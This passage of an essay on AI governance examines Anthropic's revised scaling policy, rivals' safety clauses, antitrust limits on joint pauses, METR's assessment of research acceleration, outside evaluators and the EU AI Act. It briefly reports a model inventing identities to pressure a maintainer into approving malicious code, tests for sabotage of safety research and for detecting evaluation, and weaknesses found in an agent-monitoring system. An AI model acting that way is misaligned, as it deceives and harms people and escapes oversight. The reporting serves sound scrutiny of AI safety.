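Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge. Anthropic wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

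Anthropic's announcement gave further reasons. Its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some safeguards that Anthropic might need later could be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

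These are good reasons not to promise to stop for years whatever anyone else does, but weaker reasons to drop the existing pledge, which already had an exception for careless competitors. Williams and Freund reply that if Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot, and that if it had actually paused, it would have fallen behind. They therefore preferred an open change of policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

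Williams and Freund also saw drawbacks in Anthropic giving up its public pledge to pause. Breaking the pledge would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, whereas a report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will attract less. A real pause would also have credibly warned everyone else. They worried about these losses less than other critics did, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

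Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
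| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

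"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, although the pressure to cut corners is greatest then. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the change. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about other companies, so uncertainty leaves Anthropic free to continue. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promises apply.

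If Anthropic relies on a marginal risk argument in a close race, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy does not prevent it from stopping alone. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, as Eadicicco reported, and did not wait for its rivals to do the same.

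### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 resembles Anthropic's old policy more than its new one. It requires strong safeguards from the start but lets the company relax them if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. Anthropic's 2024 exception, by contrast, could apply before the competitor had crossed a threshold. OpenAI also has to meet three conditions:

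- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because it lets outsiders dispute the decision. But the last condition is a weak limit, since OpenAI could satisfy it by being slightly more careful than the most careless developer at the frontier. That leaves the first condition as the main limit, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it. The marginal risk example above shows how a developer could honestly conclude that it had met this condition, even though the industry as a whole was taking far too much risk.

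Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from dangerous models that other companies have already released. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this step, so a competitor's release could make OpenAI's ordinary safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standard. OpenAI may change or remove this clause, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

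### A race to the top?

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company can use competition to make others more careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in his November 2026 essay and gives hiring as an example. He says many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turn down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

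Some evidence beyond Amodei's own account supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy, and some companies later introduced similar programs to block requests about biological weapons. Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, because METR and the British government were also promoting such frameworks. But the example shows that rivals will copy one another's safety measures.

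Rivals are most likely to copy measures that are cheap and easy for a job candidate to see, such as a published policy. Few candidates would know whether a company had spent enough on testing a model or had quietly accepted a doubtful result. Companies can also copy a rival that weakens its promises. Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own without adding anything in return.

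Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race both to build superintelligence and to be safe. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards are "still woefully inadequate". He also argues that Anthropic has less reason to stay in front if, as Amodei concedes, a company can still influence its rivals from second place, though less strongly. Mowshowitz likes the hiring effect but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

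The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a much broader attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, several leaders of groups that want to stop AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known online for wanting to speed it up.

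The word "quietly" is unfair to the change of February 2026, which Anthropic announced in a long post about what had and had not worked. It better describes Anthropic's amendment of a footnote in May 2025. Some of the signers have also founded AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, so they are not all disinterested either. But the main accusation does not depend on these details. Anthropic is taking part in a race that it says is dangerous, and its defence is that the world is safer with a careful company at the front. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so the company's leaders have to estimate it, and they have a great deal of money at stake in the answer.

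In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not sure whether it is wrong to build something that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By this standard, Anthropic's calls for regulation matter more than its place in the race. Williams and Freund had made a similar point in response to version 3.0. They wrote that if Anthropic believes no company can safely stop alone, it should push harder for rules that apply to all of them.

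The statement did not stop investors from backing Anthropic. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the company raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It might have raised more without the criticism.

### What rivals can check

Competitors are among the few who know enough to dispute a developer's tests. They have their own test methods, experienced staff and powerful computers, and they would gain customers if a rival's model proved unsafe.

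In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house behaviour tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers. They published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models refused less often and made more mistakes.

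Both companies reported some results that favoured their competitor, which suggests that rivals can test each other fairly. But the models were already on sale, so the exercise could not have prevented a dangerous release. Neither company checked whether the other had classified its models correctly. A rival would need an unreleased model to do that, probably a version without refusals, and the details of the developer's most sensitive tests. Few developers would give these to a competitor, which might learn how the model worked or bring forward its own launch.

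Employees who change jobs can also tell a rival or the public that their old employer ignored its own tests, although confidentiality agreements presumably still protect technical details. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use contracts that would stop current or former employees from publicly criticising it over safety. But a company hiring from a competitor has more use for technical knowledge than for information about the competitor's safety failures, and employees usually leave too late to affect a particular release.

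Publicity exposes problems faster than agreements between companies do. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for break-ins by its own models, and Anthropic found some that no agreement between the companies had uncovered. But such publicity requires that the first company be willing to embarrass itself or that its victim make the incident public.

Comparisons would be easier if developers measured the same things. OpenAI's refusal rate for Astra, for example, would mean little beside a rival's unless both companies had used the same requests. To keep its promise to match better safeguards, Anthropic likewise has to work out whose safeguards are better. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. Such standards would help outsiders too, but someone would still have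 to decide how strict to make them.

### Why rivals may go easy on each other

Developers compete for customers, but they share an interest in lenient standards. If they write a common standard together, each can object to any requirement its own models would fail, and the result may be the weakest rule they can all accept. A developer that publicly accuses a rival of recklessness may also bring regulation on itself. Two companies that regularly test each other have a reason to be lenient, because each could answer a harsh report with one of its own. The threat of retaliation also keeps the tennis players in Vermeule's example honest, but a bad call in tennis hurts the opponent, while a danger that two developers both overlook may hurt someone else.

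Competing developers can cooperate quickly when it benefits them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that train their models on the answers of American ones. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. None of them had to be persuaded, because copying threatens all of their profits, whereas a pause threatens the profits of any developer that observes it.

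Competition law makes a joint pause harder still. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, as illegal without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this category, since the developers would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

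He examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety standards. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop.
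- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when they must pause, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, the legal risk is highest.

The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm promises, notification, verification and penalties, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

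Safety may not be a good enough defence. An engineering association once defended its ban on price competition among members before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and triple damages, so they may advise against a pause that a court would eventually allow.

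The government has shown some interest in clarifying the rules on how competitors may collaborate. In February, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a public inquiry into new guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In April, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) that his staff discussed information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day". He wanted a strong American industry but did not want companies to break the law.

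Legal scrutiny of safety agreements is reasonable, because the leading developers could use one to protect their lead from newcomers, or to pause expensive development while they kept charging customers for existing models. Felstead wants a narrow exemption for safety, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. He also points out that the legal problem would largely disappear if a law required every developer to stop at the same thresholds, because they would then be complying with the law instead of acting on an agreement with each other.

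### Asking to be bound together

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to the fact that none of them could be confident the others would follow.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from inside the AI companies, warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of the whole field, but does not ask anyone to pause.

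Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives signed the open letter, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

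Signing required little, because the letter commits nobody to slow down and the government might never act on it. A company could even use the letter as an excuse to keep going until someone else builds the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have seen this problem. He signed, but added that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

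The letter still matters because the people who run these companies admitted in it that competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone. They could have claimed that their own judgement and safety frameworks were enough. Hobbes thought that agreements without force behind them were only words, and these executives were asking for help from the one institution that could supply the force. In the two-developer example, the technical tools would let each company see whether its rival had stopped, and the governance tools could be used to punish a company that had not.

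OpenAI went a little further in October, when its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing development through "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures to change the labs' incentives and monitor them. OpenAI promised detailed proposals soon. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman later took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The article predicted that OpenAI would discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

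Axios listed obstacles to slowing down, including that about 40 per cent of the US stock market's value depended on expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials feared China would take the lead if they slowed down alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was one of the eventual 1,386 signers of the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that the plan "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. Anthropic had also written in its June essay that any credible pause must settle what would trigger it, what would end it, and who would judge whether either had happened. *Pacing the Frontier* left all three questions open.

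## Can outside evaluators check the developer's verdict?

An outside evaluator could judge whether a developer has reached a dangerous threshold and, unlike the developer, need not profit from the answer. The best-documented attempt is METR's 2026 examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 5 November that year, METR published a less reassuring answer than Anthropic had given the public.

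### A threshold for the speed of research

AI models now write code and analyse results for the people who build their successors. If models do enough of this work, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has tested for them or built safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is reached when AI doubles the pace at which the company's models become more capable. METR calls this an early warning threshold. Faster research leaves less time to prepare for the next model, though it is not itself a catastrophe.

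Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, so the company has to estimate how much AI speeds it up. In its February 2026 risk report, it relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found serious faults in it. The survey had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

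METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. In METR's view, then, the conclusion was right but the report's evidence did not show that, a problem that a reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have missed.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully. This objection soon became more important than the faults in the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, notes that its findings did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model Anthropic's staff were already using.

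### One estimate in public, another in private

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered its models up to 15 July. By then, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. Anthropic wrote in the published version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

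METR also saw a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

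The public statement accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but someone who read only that statement could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. The private version showed that Anthropic might already have crossed it. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for this difference, because it is hard to see how "roughly two" would have helped a competitor build a better model.

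### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

The most valuable data concerned models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic told METR how these models scored and when most employees first had access to them, so METR could place them on the same timeline as the released models. Outsiders who track progress by public launches cannot do this, and may not notice that staff are already using a better model.

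Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer. METR therefore checked what Anthropic's measurements meant, but for the newest models it had to rely on the measurements Anthropic provided.

### How much faster?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. METR compared how quickly the number rose before and after October 2025, and got different answers depending on how it did the comparison:

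| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | Between 1.1 and 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

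The first figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. The range in the second row depends largely on how difficulty is assumed to vary among the test questions. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data cannot show which of the resulting figures is right.

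METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. Anthropic had also made fairly slow progress before late 2025, so a return to normal could look like an acceleration. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change seem more likely than a single jump.

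The news coverage left out most of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

Anthropic's threshold concerns how much of the speed-up comes from AI, so even an exact figure for the speed-up would not settle whether the company had crossed it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model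 made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight, and a person who sets up experiments much faster may still have to wait for a training run or find that none of the experiments was worth doing.

By a rough calculation, METR's central estimates could put Anthropic above or below the doubling threshold, depending on how useful AI was in 2024 and 2025, which would be very hard to establish now. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, other causes account for the remaining 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2, so AI is multiplying its pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. But that figure leaves out the help AI was already giving in the earlier period. If AI was making research 25 per cent faster in that period, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been 0.8 then and would be 1.0 now, so AI would be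 exactly doubling it.

### Low risk, but a threshold plausibly crossed

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August classification. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

These two findings are consistent because developers set an early warning threshold below the level at which they expect disaster. METR found in its October assessment that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from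 accelerating further over the next year.

METR disagreed with Anthropic less than it appeared. Anthropic had privately thought a factor of more than two was plausible, and so did METR. METR mainly corrected the impression Anthropic had given the public. It could do so because it had read both versions of the report and had the right to publish its own conclusion.

The correction came almost four months after the date the August report covered. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier pace, they made as much progress in that time as they previously would have in nearly eight months. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later. A review this late can improve the next risk report, but it cannot affect how anyone uses the models it covers while they are the newest.

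### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's publications. METR discloses near the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. It could also reveal that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended significantly on the removed material.

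METR used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the public could not see key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR noted that some of the removals were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on X that the removals made METR's work harder to check, and gave the same reason for them. McCandlish added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he was defending limits on outside review of decisions that he and the chief executive make.

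His reason is good but incomplete. If the danger is that AI research will move too fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make the danger worse. But almost any strong evidence that Anthropic has crossed this threshold will include details of how it speeds up its research, which rivals would like to have. The most important evidence about automated research will therefore tend to stay secret, whereas a company could usually disclose the number of people in an uplift trial without helping a competitor.

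The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. So besides trusting METR to describe the evidence honestly, readers had to trust its judgement, "much more than would be ideal" in METR's words.

Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra had explained why this is a problem. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but thinks they should be able to read the evidence and form their own opinion on hard scientific questions rather than rely on the evaluator's. Otherwise, nobody can tell a competent evaluator from a careless one, and a developer can more easily get away with hiring an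 evaluator that is too friendly.

Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to this ideal in its August investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, although it did not publish the prompts or code it had used. She wrote that a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic were in a much weaker position. A second evaluator could help them by examining the same secret evidence and saying publicly whether it agreed. This would reveal nothing to rivals, but the public would still have to rely on the judgement of people to whom Anthropic had given access.

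### Anthropic's own finding in November

On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with a system card that placed the model itself below the threshold. The next day, five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold.

Both statements can be true, because one is about a company and the other is about a model. Anthropic's research could double in speed because of several models together, the software its staff have built around them, and months of practice using them, without any single model being responsible. A developer that classifies its models one at a time could therefore find each of them below the threshold even after the company as a whole had passed it. When the danger comes from the total speed of research, it is better to measure the company.

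Passing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop, because neither of its promises to delay covers a close race with a careless rival. It must still address this in its risk reports. The delays it announced later in November were voluntary.

METR's reviews may have influenced the filing, since Anthropic changed its public position less than a week after METR published them. But AI could also have sped up Anthropic's research further in the almost three months after the August report. The company also had a legal reason to be frank, because investors can sue over a misleading statement in such a filing.

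Investors may have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) had read an earlier version of the filing in October and concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. On this reading, Anthropic was telling shareholders that it needed automated research to succeed, even though its safety policy describes such research as a danger. An admission that doesn't put investors off is weaker evidence of candour than one that would lower the share price.

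### What makes a check independent?

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's members are embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the developer. Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

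Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should neither own shares in the developer nor depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest. But an evaluator with no shares can still be a poor check if it sees too little, cannot publish, or is easy to ignore. The main types compare as follows:

| Evaluator | Who chooses and pays it | What it can see | What it can publish |
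|---|---|---|---|
| METR in its autumn assessment | Anthropic let it in and gave it free use of models, but no money | Internal data and interviews, with Anthropic free to refuse requests | Its conclusions, with evidence removed at Anthropic's request |
| METR's embedded team | Anthropic let it in | Almost as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | The results of its risk assessments |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Models, including some that developers supply for testing | Its methods and results |
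| A commercial firm | Normally the developer | What its contract allows | What its contract allows |

#### Choosing and paying

Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to please it. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them. A large consulting firm may have a further conflict of interest if it also sells other services to the developer or uses the developer's products in its work for clients.

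METR avoids the payment problem but depends on developers for access. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and acknowledges that these companies have given it access and free use of their models. Because it works with several developers, METR could survive losing one, but it would lose its inside access to that company. METR noted in its assessment of Anthropic that its willingness to criticise the removal of evidence could affect its future access. It criticised the removals anyway, but readers of a published report cannot tell which points an evaluator decided not to press.

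Developers also compete with evaluators for staff, because few people can do this work. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work, which was a reasonable response. Such conflicts will probably come up often, since a developer that sells shares worth billions can usually pay far more than a nonprofit.

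The government pays for the UK AI Security Institute, so a developer cannot threaten its income. But the institute may still not be neutral, because a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country, or wants to use their models, might not welcome a harsh finding about one of them. Replacing one interested party with another helps only if the second has less at stake or someone can check its findings.

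#### Seeing

An evaluator that has to request each piece of evidence can ask only about things it already suspects. Embedded evaluators can read internal discussions and follow up on anything odd. Six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and access to almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

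Embedded evaluators could also stay to check whether a developer fixes the problems they find. In the summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the ones that affected the system in actual use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified the fixes.

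Outside evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may begin to adopt the staff's assumptions. They may also hesitate to embarrass colleagues they like. Rotating the evaluators would reduce these problems, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Even generous access does not help if the developer can decide what the evaluator investigates. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. The division of computing power is one of the few ways an outsider can tell whether a company's spending matches its statements about safety. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the check, but the public knows it was dropped only because METR disclosed it.

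#### Publishing

Developers have usually wanted some control over what evaluators publish. For its spring 2026 study of four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the headline of the Japanese report on the company's embedded evaluators. This protection is important because a developer with a veto could allow only favorable verdicts to be published. But the autumn assessment shows that an evaluator can lose a lot of evidence even when it fully controls its verdict.

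Anthropic wrote in October that it "can't publicly share all the information relevant to our safety work", because some of it could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It hopes that evaluators will close the gap between its understanding of its systems and that of outsiders. Mowshowitz thought well of the August risk report and was grateful for how much it revealed, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

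The UK AI Security Institute has published its own tests of developers' models in some detail. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. The researchers looked for signs that it would sabotage safety research and tested whether it could tell it was being evaluated. Publishing this detail lets other researchers criticise the methods, which is the sort of openness Cotra wants. Such openness is easier when the institute designs the experiment itself than when an assessment uses a company's internal records. The study covered four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, so the public again received a verdict on models that were no longer the newest.

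#### Acting on the finding

None of these evaluators could order Anthropic to withhold a model, but they can still influence what it does. The UK AI Security Institute's nonbinding August report on Mythos 5 contributed to Anthropic's training pause. Anthropic later disclosed that the model had invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

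The institute's finding was easy to act on because it described something a model had plainly done. METR's finding that Anthropic had "plausibly" crossed a threshold gave the company much more room to disagree. Anthropic's policy could have required it to treat the threshold as crossed after such a finding unless it published a convincing reply. That would have put the burden of proof on the company, which had the evidence, and given it a reason to keep more of that evidence public.

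A binding rule would also give a small evaluator great power over a company worth more than a trillion dollars, with no obvious way to appeal. Cotra doubts that the science is ready for evaluators to certify that a model is safe. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She wants outside investigators to focus for now on producing and publishing evidence from which shared standards could develop. If she is right, an evaluator with the power to stop a model today would often have to use its own judgement on ambiguous results, just as developers do. It would have less reason than a developer to favour release, but people could reasonably object to obeying it without seeing the evidence.

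## Can legislation or a court overrule the developer?

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what to do about it and how much of the evidence readers saw. A legislature could give officials a legal right to that evidence and the power to forbid a release. The European Union has done so for the most capable models on its market. California and New York mostly require developers to publish their own rules and follow them. Courts can order a company to stop, but only if someone sues, which usually happens after something has gone wrong.

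### Europe: the developer argues and the Commission decides

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It puts extra duties on the developer of any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

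Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Such capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than a set number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which was 10²⁵ in the Act as passed.

Computing power is a crude sign of danger, since a small model trained on the right data could be better at designing viruses than a much larger one. But it leaves much less room for dispute than the wording of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run took.

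*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text as amended to 27 July 2026, sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the limit, or of learning that it will pass it.
2. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks, because of its particular characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds this argument too weak, it rejects it, and the model counts as one with systemic risk.
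4. The Commission may also put a model in the class on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only for new reasons.

At Anthropic, two executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the Commission's procedure, the developer has to persuade an outsider, and doubt counts against the developer. A developer cannot avoid classification by staying quiet, because the Commission can classify a model that nobody reported to it.

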